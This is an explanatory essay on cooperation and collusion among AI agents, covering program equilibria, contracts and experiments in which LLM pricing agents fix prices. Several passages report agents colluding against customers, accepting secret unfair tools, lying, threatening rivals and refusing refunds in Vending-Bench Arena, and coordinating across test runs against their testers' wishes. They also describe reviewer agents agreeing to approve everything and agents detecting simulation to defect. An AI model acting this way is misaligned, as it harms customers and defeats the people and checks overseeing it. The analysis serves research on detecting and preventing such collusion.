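An agent that knows it is playing against a copy might reason that the copy will probably make the same choice. Suppose it expects the copy to match its choice with probability *m*, whichever choice that is. Cooperating then earns 3*m* on average, and defecting earns *m* + 5(1 − *m*), or 5 − 4*m*. On this reasoning, it should cooperate if *m* is above 5/7, or about 71%.

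In Howard's version of an argument for cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma, two fully rational players in the same position must reach the same decision, just as two good students get the same answer to a sum. They will therefore both cooperate or both defect, and both cooperating is better. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces the argument to Rapoport in the 1960s. Douglas Hofstadter later called this "superrationality".

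The game theorist Ken Binmore rejected it. He thought a rational player has to consider that opponents may reason differently, and should be able to exploit them if they play badly. Otherwise the player is like a bridge expert who keeps losing and explains that he would have won if the others had played correctly.

A deeper objection is that, even between perfect copies, A's choice doesn't cause B's, and A earns more by defecting whatever B does. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) notes, citing Brams and Lewis, that this is the same dispute as in Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. You can also take an open box containing $1,000. Whatever the closed box contains, taking both gets you $1,000 more than taking the closed box alone, yet the people who take it alone are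 usually the ones who get the million.

Under causal decision theory, you should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and defect against your copy, because your choice can't change what is already settled. Evidential decision theory recommends taking one box and cooperating, because you would be happier to learn you had made that choice. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) argues for defecting in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, but it assumes that each player knows little about how the other decides. Exact copies know a great deal about how the other decides, so the argument doesn't directly apply to them.

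The evidential argument is also easy to misapply to LLM agents. Suppose an agent knows that its model defects 95% of the time and that each copy chooses independently. Two copies will match about 90% of the time, but an agent that happens to cooperate should still expect its copy to defect. The chance of a match has to meet the 71% threshold for agents that cooperate, too.

One copy's behaviour is good evidence of what another will do in the same situation. A forecaster can use that evidence without settling the dispute over whether the agents themselves should reason this way.

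### Programs that read each other

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, changes what the players choose. Each submits a program, each program can read the other's text, and the programs then pick the actions. Consider this program for the Prisoner's Dilemma: if the other program is identical to this one, cooperate, and otherwise defect. These are A's payoffs when the players can submit this program or one of two simpler ones:

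| A's program | B cooperates only with an identical program | B always cooperates | B always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperates only with an identical program** | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| **Always cooperates** | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **Always defects** | 1 | 5 | 1 |

If B submits the matching program, A gets 3 by submitting the same one. If A submits any other program, B's program defects and A gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, so the pair is a *program equilibrium*, a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs. Both players cooperate even though they meet only once. Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium.

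Cooperation that depends on two programs having identical code is very fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one program makes both defect, even though the comment doesn't change how the program runs. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques.

Their fix is a program called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it and cooperates only if it finds one. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, no program can exploit FairBot. But it isn't obvious what two FairBots do when they meet, since each one's choice seems to depend on the other's.

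Two FairBots cooperate because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Under this theorem, a proof system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. A proof of the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot" would make it true, because FairBot would find the proof and cooperate. The proof system can verify this from FairBot's code, so by Löb's theorem it can prove the statement. Both FairBots then find the proof and cooperate, even if their programmers used different languages. A real program can search only proofs up to some length, but the result still holds if the limit is high enough.

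FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which earns it 3 when it could have earned 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore propose PrudentBot, which also requires a proof, before it cooperates, that the other program would defect against one that always defects.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, uses simulation instead of proof. His program cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's choice. When two of these programs play each other, A's program simulates B's, which simulates A's, and so on until one of them cooperates immediately. Each earlier program in the chain copies that choice, so both players cooperate. At ε = 0.1, a chain contains 10 programs on average.

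If ε is small, defecting against this program earns less than cooperating with it. At ε = 0.1, the program cooperates 10% of the time with an opponent that always defects, so the opponent earns 5 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9 = 1.4, less than half of the 3 it would get by cooperating. Defecting only some of the time also earns less than 3.

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that these repairs are compatible. Oesterheld's simulating program cooperates with FairBot and, after a small adjustment, with PrudentBot. None of them cooperates with the program that accepts only identical text.

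Simulation gets harder with three players. If each program simulates both of the others nine times out of ten, each simulation starts 1.8 new ones on average, and the process may never end. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines when they stop. Without a shared sequence, simulation can't produce every equilibrium that Tennenholtz's method can.

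### Too many equilibria

Tennenholtz's method can support many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. The players can agree on any combination of actions, including random ones, and write it into a shared program. Each player's copy carries out its part if all the program texts match, and otherwise punishes whoever submitted a different one. The punishment holds that player to the lowest payoff the others can force on it, which is 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 2 in Chicken and 7 in Aumann's Stag Hunt. Tennenholtz proves that any combination giving every player at least this minimum is an equilibrium.

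In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, the shared program could have A always cooperate while B cooperates a third of the time. A would get 1 on average and B about 4.33. A has no reason to submit a different program, because it would still get at most 1.

Theory predicts that both players will defect in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma if they can't read each other's programs. If they can, theory also allows mutual cooperation and a continuous range of lopsided bargains. To predict the outcome, a forecaster would need to know which programs the players are likely to settle on, and the theorem doesn't help with that.

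### Promises that depend on other promises

Players can get this effect without exchanging whole programs. Suppose each can sign a statement that reads "I will cooperate if the other player has signed this too, and otherwise I will defect". A platform trusted by both players checks the signatures and carries out the signers' actions. A player who doesn't sign still chooses freely, and defects.

| | B signs | B doesn't sign |
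|---|---|---|
| **A signs** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **A doesn't sign** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Signing is never worse than not signing, and it is better if the other player signs. Once both have signed, neither can gain by backing out. The commitment needs to be conditional, because a player bound to cooperate unconditionally gets 0 when the other defects.

A promise to sign a binding agreement is also easier to believe than a promise to cooperate, because a player who doesn't intend to sign gains nothing by promising to.

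Even an imperfect check can make honest signing the better choice. Suppose a player can fake a signature, and the platform catches the fake with probability *v*. A successful fake earns 5 and a failed one earns 1, for an average of 5 − 4*v*. Honest signing earns 3, so faking earns less on average if the platform catches more than half of fakes.

A contract can also work through payments. If anyone who defects against a cooperator must pay the cooperator 3, the defector ends up with 2 instead of 5, and the cooperator with 3 instead of 0. Cooperating then earns more whatever the other player does.

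Businesses already use conditional commitments. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of sellers who promise to match any competitor's lower price. If both kettle shops make this promise, neither can win customers by undercutting the other. Research cited in the paper found that such promises can make the monopoly price every seller's best choice.

### Why an LLM agent is hard to verify

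An LLM agent's choices come from billions of weights, and reading the weights doesn't reveal what the agent will do. Cooper and colleagues note that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, which would rule out FairBot's approach. They suggest treating the prompt as the program instead. A prompt is readable, but the same prompt can produce different choices on different runs.

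An agent can simulate another without anyone understanding the weights, but it needs access to the other agent's model, prompt and everything in its context, which a rival firm is unlikely to share. The method also relies on simulated programs being unable to tell that they are in a simulation. If a language model noticed that it was being simulated, it could cooperate in the simulation and then defect in the real game.

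Agents may still know something about each other, such as which company made the other's model. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of partial knowledge. In its model, each program is told only how likely it is that the other player submitted each possible program. In the paper's Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, more transparency allowed more cooperation in equilibrium and led to more cooperation when successful programs spread through a simulated population. Duclaux and colleagues see this partly as a danger, because agents assigned to check each other's work could use the same knowledge to collude.

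### Language models that write programs

An LLM agent can avoid the problem of unreadable weights by writing a short program to act for it. The other agent then has to understand the program. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested this by asking models to predict whether each of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% of the time when the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

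Those scores are comfortably above the 50% detection rate that a conditional promise needs, but they come from an easier task. People wrote these programs for research and weren't trying to fool anyone reading the code. A program that cooperates with an easily exploited opponent may also still defect against a different one.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents running Kimi K2, an open-weight model, write programs to play each other. Each agent wrote ten programs, one after another, and could see the other's previous program. The first programs used the opponent's code most, and later ones used it much less. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each pair of programs played ten rounds, the agents moved towards versions of tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat needs only a record of past moves, so the cooperation in this experiment is weak evidence about whether language models can cooperate by reading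 each other's code.

Some of the agents had instructions to deceive when it helped, but they didn't do much better than their opponents. In a simulated population playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, either cooperative or deceptive agents could take over, depending on the starting mix.

### Language models that sign contracts

Contracts have produced clearer results. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four games where defecting is tempting, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. With contracts, each agent proposed a set of payments that depended on the players' actions. The agents voted on the proposals, and the winner took effect only if everyone accepted it. The paper also tested a mediator that plays for any agent that delegates to it, repeated play with the same partner, and play with changing partners whose records are visible. The table shows the average share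 of the gain from full cooperation that the agents achieved.

| Arrangement | Share of the gain |
|---|---|
| **One round, nothing added** | 7% |
| **Changing partners, with a record** | 23–32% |
| **Repeated play with the same partner** | 59% |
| **Mediator** | 70% |
| **Contract** | 80% |

Without any of these arrangements, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost all the time, as the theory predicts for a single round. Tewolde and colleagues prove that each arrangement can support full cooperation in equilibrium, at least if players who see a record of past play can see far enough back. They also point out that it remains an equilibrium for everyone to defect and reject any contract, so the theory doesn't predict the ranking in the table.

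The gains from contracts were uneven. On a scale where 1 is what a player gets when everyone cooperates, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 1.14 with its reasoning turned off, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" to models that defected.

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) compared contracts with ordinary promises. Two copies of a model each had to cross a board of red and blue squares, and each step used up a chip of the matching colour. One player had red chips and the other had blue, so they often needed to supply chips for each other's steps.

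When the agents could only promise to pay, they failed to pay 32% of the time on average, sometimes because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3-30B. When Shi and colleagues assigned promises to nine models, Qwen3-30B broke the fewest, so its record there would have been a very poor guide to its behaviour in this game.

Wyse and colleagues then let the agents negotiate a contract before moving. In one version, a judge model turned the agreement into code that made the payments automatically. In another, the agreement stayed in ordinary language, and the judge reread the negotiation each turn to decide whether the agreement covered the move. On boards where neither player could finish alone, both finished in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with the coded contract and 46% with the ordinary-language contract.

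The two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, usually fewer than the players needed. Players with coded contracts made further deals for help as they went along. Those with contracts in ordinary language made about half as many, and when they turned one down, they nearly always gave their existing contract as a reason.

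## When does communication lead to collusion?

Sellers usually can't use a contract to keep prices high, because courts don't enforce price-fixing agreements. The agreement therefore has to be worth keeping for each seller. Economists have worked out when this can happen among sellers that compete repeatedly, and the conditions don't depend on whether the sellers exchange messages.

### The condition for holding a high price

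Suppose several shops sell the same kettle, which costs each of them $20. Every day, 240 customers buy from the cheapest shop, as long as it charges no more than $40. Shops that tie for the lowest price split the customers equally. If the shops competed for only one day, they would undercut each other until the price was about $20 and nobody made a profit.

At $40, the shops together earn 240 × $20 = $4,800 a day, as much as a monopolist would. If there are three shops, each gets $1,600. A shop that charges a cent less takes almost the whole $4,800 that day, but if the others charge $20 from the next day on, it never makes a profit again.

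Whether the one good day is worth it depends on the *discount factor*, δ, which is the value today of a dollar of profit tomorrow. It is below 1 because money earns interest, or because the market might close before tomorrow. If *n* shops share a monopoly profit of Π a day, holding the price is worth

Π/*n* × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = Π/(*n*(1 − δ)).

Undercutting is worth Π. Holding the price is at least as good when *n*(1 − δ) is no more than 1, which means

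δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

For three shops, δ must be at least 2/3. At 2/3, earning $1,600 a day forever is worth three days' income, or $4,800, the same as undercutting. With eight shops, each gets only $600 a day, so δ must be at least 7/8. If δ is 0.8, three shops can hold the price but eight can't, because sharing is worth $8,000 to each of three shops and only $3,000 to each of eight, compared with $4,800 from undercutting.

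Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, derive this condition and restate it as a limit on the interest rate. The rate per round can be at most 1/(*n* − 1), which is 50% for three sellers and about 14% for eight. If shops change their prices daily and borrow at 5% a year, the condition allows even 7,000 of them to hold the price, although a cartel that size is implausible. Sellers who can change prices quickly are usually patient enough to collude, but they still have to agree on a price and notice when somebody breaks the agreement.

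The threat to return to $20 is believable because pricing at cost is a Nash equilibrium of the one-day game. If the others charge $20, no shop can gain by charging anything else.

### What is left for messages to do

Under this condition, whether a high price is worth holding depends only on the number of sellers and the discount factor. Free messages change neither, so they can't make a high price worth holding if it wasn't already.

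Messages can help sellers choose a price. The monopoly profit cancelled out of the condition, so if the shops can sustain a price of $40, they can also sustain $39 or $25. Charging $20 every day is an equilibrium too. Ivaldi and colleagues note that theory doesn't predict which of these equilibria will emerge. A shop that wants a higher price can send a message suggesting $40 before anyone loses a sale, whereas without messages it has to raise its own price first and sell nothing until the others follow.

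Like the promise to hunt stag, the suggestion is self-committing if δ is high enough, but it isn't self-signalling, because a shop that plans to undercut also wants the others to charge $40. Theory alone therefore can't settle how much talking helps, so we need experiments.

### What talking did for human sellers

In *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, Fonseca and Normann (2012) ran almost exactly this game with 168 students. The product cost nothing to make, 300 simulated customers would pay up to 100, and the cheapest seller got all of them. The groups first played without talking and then with a minute of typed chat before each round. Each phase lasted at least 20 rounds, then continued after each round with a probability of 5/6, which acts as the discount factor.

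| Sellers | Discount factor needed | Average price without chat | Average price with chat | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 0.50 | 50.4 | 93.5 | 43.1 |
| **4** | 0.75 | 6.0 | 81.3 | 75.3 |
| **6** | 0.83 | 2.5 | 65.0 | 62.5 |
| **8** | 0.88 | 1.1 | 55.2 | 54.1 |

The prices are the ones customers paid. Some groups of four played two phases without chat, and their prices stayed near zero, so practice can't explain the rise.

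The condition predicts neither column well. Four sellers could have held a high price without talking but didn't manage it. Eight sellers should have failed even with chat, because 5/6 is less than 7/8, yet their average price was 55. The guarantee of 20 rounds shouldn't have helped them, because if everyone expects a collapse in round 21, each seller has a reason to undercut in round 20, and so on back to the first round, as in a game with a known final round.

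Chat made the most difference to groups of four. Groups of two got halfway to the monopoly price without it, so they had less to gain. Larger groups colluded very little without chat, but found it harder to get every seller to keep to an agreement. If AI agents resemble people in this respect, the effect of messages will depend heavily on how well the agents collude without them.

### AI sellers with a private channel

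Anthropic put three to eight agents with the same wholesale cost into a pricing game and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which part of the market. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

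When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but matching prices alone don't prove it, because sellers with equal costs that compete fiercely also charge the same price. Anthropic doesn't report the price levels, which would distinguish the two cases and show how much the private channel added. Whether the silent agents had talked before also matters. Four human sellers who had chatted in an earlier phase averaged 67 after Fonseca and Normann switched the chat off, compared with 6 for groups that had never talked.

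An older experiment, *Shall We Team Up* (2024), suggests that communication speeds up collusion. Agents that could communicate made explicit price agreements within the first 30 rounds, while those that couldn't took about 200 rounds to start raising their prices.

### Higher prices but fewer sales

Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, compared two versions of a market that differed only in whether sellers could message each other. In both, five sellers and five buyers, all running GPT-4.1, traded metal for 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer, and an agent could trade one lot per round. The software matched the highest bids with the lowest asking prices and set each trade's price halfway between the two. In the version with messages, each seller could send the others a message every round, which they read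 in the next. The researchers ran ten sessions of each version.

| | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| **Without messages** | $87.71 | $612.82 |
| **With messages** | $90.52 | $450.60 |

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that sellers collude more when they can talk. The talking sellers' private reasoning, as rated by a second model, contained more attempts to coordinate, and their asking prices were higher and grew more alike over the session. But they earned less than the silent sellers. If the average prices are typical, the silent sellers sold about 80 lots per session and the talking sellers about 43, out of a possible 150. The talking sellers apparently encouraged each other to hold out for prices that buyers wouldn't pay.

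Even the price rise is weak evidence of collusion. The confidence intervals of the two versions overlap for both price and profit. Agrawal and colleagues also treat $90 as the competitive price because it is halfway between the seller's cost and the buyer's valuation. But with five buyers and five sellers who each trade one lot, every price between $80 and $100 makes supply equal demand, so a trade at $90.52 could result from collusion or from ordinary bargaining.

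In another version, each seller also received a message from its chief executive, saying that management was tracking the average price of its trades and would decommission it if its margins weren't healthy. The average trade price rose to $96.26, but total profit was only $377.81, from roughly 23 lots. Even a seller acting alone would have had good reason to refuse to sell at low prices after reading that message.

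### AI sellers with no messages at all

Agents can also reach high prices without communicating. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that pricing agents did so quickly and without being told to. Small changes in the wording of the prompt greatly affected how high the prices went, and concerns about price wars contributed to the high prices.

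*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) compared four models in a market with four sellers and no communication. They were the cheapest current models from Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and OpenAI, with reasoning set as low as possible. Lee ran 20 markets of each kind for 200 rounds each. Lee prompted the agents to pursue long-run profit, without mentioning rivals' strategies or coordination. Agents saw the last 20 rounds of prices and a short note they had written to themselves.

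The products in this market differ slightly, so a seller that undercuts the others doesn't take all their customers. A unit costs 1 to make, the competitive equilibrium price is 1.33, and the price that maximises joint profit is 2.05. At that price each seller earns 0.201 a round, compared with 0.082 in the competitive equilibrium. By Lee's demand formula, the best a seller can do by undercutting three rivals at 2.05 is 0.355. The condition then becomes

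δ ≥ (0.355 − 0.201)/(0.355 − 0.082),

or about 0.56. Four sellers of identical goods would need 0.75, so a high price is easier to hold here than in the kettle market.

Lee measures collusion by profit, with 0% for the competitive equilibrium and 100% for the monopoly outcome. These are the results when all four sellers ran the same model:

| Model | Share of the monopoly gain | What usually happened |
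|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 79% | Prices settled between 1.75 and 2.25 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite** | 72% | Prices settled near the monopoly level, or stuck at 3.00 |
| **DeepSeek Flash** | 24% | Half the markets ended near the competitive price |
| **GPT-5 nano** | −15% | Prices drifted well above the monopoly level |

GPT's negative score doesn't mean that it competed. Its average price was 2.62, so high that many customers bought nothing.

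The first price mattered a great deal. Every Gemini agent opened at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50, both above the monopoly price. The agents then cut their prices for up to 30 rounds, after which they mostly stopped. In four of the 20 Gemini markets, the agents kept their prices at 3.00 throughout. A market with two Gemini and two Claude agents scored 92%, the highest of any combination, but a market with one agent of each of the four models scored only 2%.

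The agents' notes to themselves predicted their behaviour poorly. DeepSeek's notes mentioned collusion in 34% of rounds, more often than Claude's or Gemini's, but its markets were much more competitive than theirs.

The number of sellers matters too, though not exactly as the condition predicts. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), prices rose by 22% with two silent agents that considered future profits, 36% with three, 11% with four and only 3% with five. Agents that considered only the current round priced competitively, as theory predicts.

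### Estimating what messages add

Lee's results limit how much messages could add in that market, because sellers can't jointly earn more than a monopolist. Four Claude agents get 79% of the gain without messages, so messages could add at most 21 percentage points. The limit is 28 points for Gemini, 76 for DeepSeek and 98 for the market with all four models. Real markets may often resemble the mixed one, since rival firms can buy their agents from different companies. A pricing test in which every seller runs the same Claude model could therefore make messages look almost irrelevant, even if they would matter a great deal between rivals using different models.

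Agents that communicate may still collude less than the maximum possible. GPT-5 nano's notes rarely mentioned cooperation, and it changed its price in almost half of the last 50 rounds when playing its own copies, so it might agree to a price and then not keep to it. In the double auction, messages raised the price by $2.81, only 14% of the gap between cost and valuation, and profit didn't rise. Chat between human sellers raised prices by between 43% and 75% of the possible range. These markets differ too much for their results to be averaged into a single estimate.

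Messages may now save agents less time than they used to. Lee's Claude agents settled on a common price within 10 to 15 rounds without communicating, much sooner than the silent agents in *Shall We Team Up*. Anthropic's agents, which had a private channel, needed three rounds. But Lee's agents had an easier task, because they started with high prices and only had to stop cutting them. In a market that starts near cost, some agent has to raise its price first, which is clearly easier if it can write "shall we all go to $40?" to the others.

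Messages could even lower prices. In the Gemini markets stuck at 3.00, each seller earned less than half what it would have earned by competing normally. An agreement to charge 2.05 would have helped both the sellers and their customers. By Lee's measure, customers were worse off on average with four Gemini or four GPT agents than they would have been with a perfect cartel.

Agents can also propose a cartel without doing anything to make it work. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested this in a financial market where traders know what an asset is worth. Buying or selling heavily moves the price against them, so two traders earn more if both hold back. In the version they analyse, each trader orders 0.71 units for each unit of value when competing, but in a cartel each would order 0.53 and earn an eighth more.

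When two traders running the small model Qwen3-8B could send one message per round, 79% to 84% of their messages proposed acting together, and none contained a threat. When Tran and Yu forced one trader to stop cooperating in copies of the market, the other didn't respond. The agents had suggested the high price but not the price war that the condition depends on.

It is also unclear whether the threat of punishment kept prices high in Lee's silent markets. After round 30, when a rival newly undercut them, Claude agents lowered their own price in the next round only 18% of the time, and Gemini agents 22% of the time. Prices may have stayed high simply because few agents tried to undercut. If so, a message that changes agents' starting prices could have a lasting effect, even if nobody would punish a seller for ignoring it.

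### Offering agents a secret advantage

In the pricing experiments, the researchers decided whether the agents could talk. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, let the agents decide. They used two games for four players:

- In Liar's Bar, players put cards face down and say what they are. Only the next player can challenge the claim, and whoever loses a challenge runs a higher risk of elimination.
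- In Cleanup, players collect apples that stop growing if nobody cleans a shared river. They can also freeze each other for a few turns.

The researchers offered an agent one of two tools, a private message channel or a private strategy hint. They told the agent that the tool was secret and unfair to the other players. If the agent accepted, it chose a partner, and the tool worked only if the partner also agreed. Refusing carried no penalty.

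Ten of the 12 models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time, often while acknowledging in their explanations that the tools were unfair. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every time.

A textbook player that cares only about its score would accept the channel, since it can ignore any message. The two refusals are therefore harder to explain, and they depended on the wording of the offer. When the offer left out the language about unfairness, Claude accepted the channel every time and the hint 49% of the time. Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hint 90% of the time. Four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also accepted the tools when the description was neutral.

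Zeng and Rudzicz then offered the models useful tools that every player could use on equal terms. Qwen accepted them every time, so it did distinguish fair from unfair help when the offer made the difference clear. Claude refused these tools too, though it had accepted a secret channel with a neutral description, so its refusals don't obviously depend on fairness.

The instructions also mattered for some models. Removing the instruction to maximise survival and points cut GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hint from 100% to 14%, but the model still accepted the channel every time. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance fell to 24% for the hint and 68% for the channel. The eight open-weight models didn't change their answers.

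Agents that were willing to collude didn't always form an alliance. GPT-4.1 always accepted the hint, but it chose Claude as its partner 97% of the time, and Claude turned down every invitation. Only 3% of the hints offered to GPT-4.1 led to a working alliance, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which nearly always chose GPT-4.1. A forecast based only on GPT-4.1's acceptance rate would have predicted far too much collusion in this group.

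Zeng and Rudzicz ran full games with four small models to see what happens once a tool is working. Partners coordinated against the other two players, and the gap in scores lasted. The channel gives better evidence of collusion here than the hint. In Liar's Bar, the hint includes an instruction not to challenge a partner, even when the player suspects a bluff, so an agent that obeys it is following instructions.

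### Cartels that came from training

Vending-Bench Arena is a simulation in which AI agents run competing vending-machine businesses. Anderson reports that Claude lied to others there, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic blamed two kinds of training, one specific to business tasks and the other meant to make Claude harder for hostile agents to exploit. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out of Claude Opus 4.8.

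Comparing two versions of a model gives stronger evidence about causes than comparing different companies' models, which differ in many ways. In Vending-Bench Arena, the two versions played the same game with the same opportunities to talk, but only one formed cartels. A game theorist could not have predicted this difference from the game's payoffs alone. The comparison doesn't show which kind of training was responsible.

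Agents that trust everyone lose badly to liars, as the experiments with a planted liar in the Stag Hunt showed, so developers have reason to train tougher agents. But in this case, tougher agents apparently also became more willing to collude against their customers.

### Channels that nobody provided

Agents have also coordinated when their developers or testers expected them to work alone. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did so, and in August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that instances of Claude Mythos 5 had coordinated across separate test runs.

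Anderson classes both cases as collusion in settings that were meant to be independent. No rival sellers or customers were involved, but the agents worked together against the wishes of the people who had set their tasks. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under another agent's direction was part of the cause, because it made them more willing to defer to one another. The cartels in Vending-Bench Arena came from training agents to do well in business and resist opponents. Neither cooperative nor competitive training reliably prevents collusion.

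Both incidents also show that a prediction can fail before anyone calculates an equilibrium. Someone who expects agents to work alone will analyse each one as a separate decision-maker. That analysis describes the wrong situation if the agents can reach each other, because they are then players in a game with messages.

The effect of leaving messages out of a model depends on the game. In repeated pricing, leaving them out doesn't change which prices are possible, but it can make a forecaster expect the wrong one. Four students sold at 6 when they couldn't chat and at 81 once they could. In Liar's Bar, a secret channel lets partners tell each other what cards they hold, so a model without messages misrepresents what the players know.

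The error can be just as large when agents check each other's work. Suppose three agents review a change to some code, and each wrongly approves a bad change 10% of the time. If they decide independently, all three will approve a bad change once in 1,000 cases. If they agree beforehand to approve everything, they will approve it every time, and testing each reviewer alone would not reveal this.

A forecaster deciding whether a model needs to include messages has to look beyond the chat channel to anything that one agent can change and another can see. Anthropic's sellers used a public listings board. Agrawal and colleagues point out that a seller in their auction could lower its asking price by one cent to signal that it wanted to cooperate. The price is then both an action and a message, so agents can still signal through it after the chat channel is removed.

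## What keeps collusion going, and what stops it?

An owner or regulator could try to break up a cartel by removing the agents' chat channel, changing their incentives, limiting what they see or remember, or bringing in different agents. Which of these works depends on what keeps the collusion going.

In the theory of repeated pricing, it is the threat of a price war, which works only if sellers are patient enough and rivals notice undercutting. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* gives a formula that combines the two conditions. For two kettle shops that split the customers at $40, it reduces to

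δ ≥ 1/(1 + ρ),

where δ is the discount factor and ρ is the probability that the rival detects undercutting. If the rival always notices, δ must be at least 1/2. If it notices a quarter of the time, δ must be at least 0.8.

### Sellers that differ

The paper tested these predictions with pairs of agents in a market where the competitive price is $1.47 and the monopoly price is $1.92. Patient agents were prompted to value the next round's profit at 95% of this round's, and impatient agents were prompted to ignore future profits. Each DeepSeek result is an average over ten markets, and each GPT-5-mini result is an average over five. The percentages compare prices with the competitive price.

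| Pair of sellers | DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| **Both patient** | $1.80 (+22%) | $2.31 (+57%) |
| **One patient, one impatient** | $1.62 (+10%) | $2.00 (+36%) |
| **Both patient, one can't see the other's past prices** | $1.58 (+7%) | $2.09 (+42%) |
| **Both impatient** | $1.47 (0%) | $1.05 (−29%) |

In DeepSeek's markets, either kind of difference between the sellers weakened collusion, as the theory predicts. The same seems true of GPT-5-mini, but its patient pairs had raised their prices above the most profitable level. Under the market's demand formula, two sellers earn about 96% of the extra profit a monopoly would bring if they both charge $2.00, but only about 14% if they both charge $2.31. When one GPT agent was impatient, customers paid less, but the pair came much closer to earning monopoly profits.

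A difference in model size had little effect on price. When the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model faced a 14-billion-parameter version, prices settled at $1.78, or 21% above the competitive level. The paper suggests that unequal models can stabilise collusion because one leads and the other follows. In the run it describes, the larger model held its price near $1.82 while the smaller one experimented, then learned to match it. This is plausible, since two sellers aiming for a high price still have to settle on the same one, and a steady leader gives the follower a price to match. But the unequal pairs took 458 rounds on average to settle, compared with 195 for equal pairs, and their price was no higher than that of equal pairs. The size gap didn't prevent collusion, but the claim that it helps depends on the paper's interpretation of that one run.

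Mixing models from different companies isn't a dependable safeguard either. Across all of Lee's mixed markets, collusion was not significantly lower than in markets where every seller used the same model. Adding Gemini, which set high opening prices, made mixed markets more collusive than single-model markets of the same models. Adding Claude made them less collusive, and two GPT agents out of four were enough to stop any market from settling.

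Adding sellers may also reduce collusion less than it seems to. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* found much smaller price rises with four or five sellers than with two, but it measured them all from $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price for four sellers is $1.33, and their actual price of $1.63 is about 23% above that, much the same as with two sellers. For five sellers the figure is about 15%, although their prices never settled.

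### Telling agents not to collude

A simple instruction to avoid collusion led two patient GPT-5-mini agents to cut their price from $2.31 to $1.04, just above their unit cost of $1. At that price a seller earns about a tenth of what it would earn in ordinary competition, so its owner would have a strong reason to delete the instruction.

The same approach, a written ban on collusion in the prompt, made no reliable difference in another market, even though GPT-5 Mini was one of the three models tested. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had pairs of firms choose how much of two goods to produce. The firms could collude by dividing the market, with each concentrating on one good. An agent told not to fix prices can lower its price, but it may not classify specialising in one good as collusion.

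In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) found that a warning in the prompt lowered the prices of DeepSeek-V3.1 agents, but not all the way to the competitive level.

### Two agents and a rule they can't satisfy

Collusion can also outlast the incentive that started it. Cahyono (2026) studied this in *Sticky Collusion*, using a task designed by Shi, Zhang and Yang. Two agents, Alice and Bob, each check a piece of code for bugs and then judge whether the other did its check correctly. The rule allows an agent to accept the other's check only after receiving the complete log of it. A log runs to at least 2,000 characters, and each agent can send only two messages of 200 characters, so the only verdict that follows the rule is "reject".

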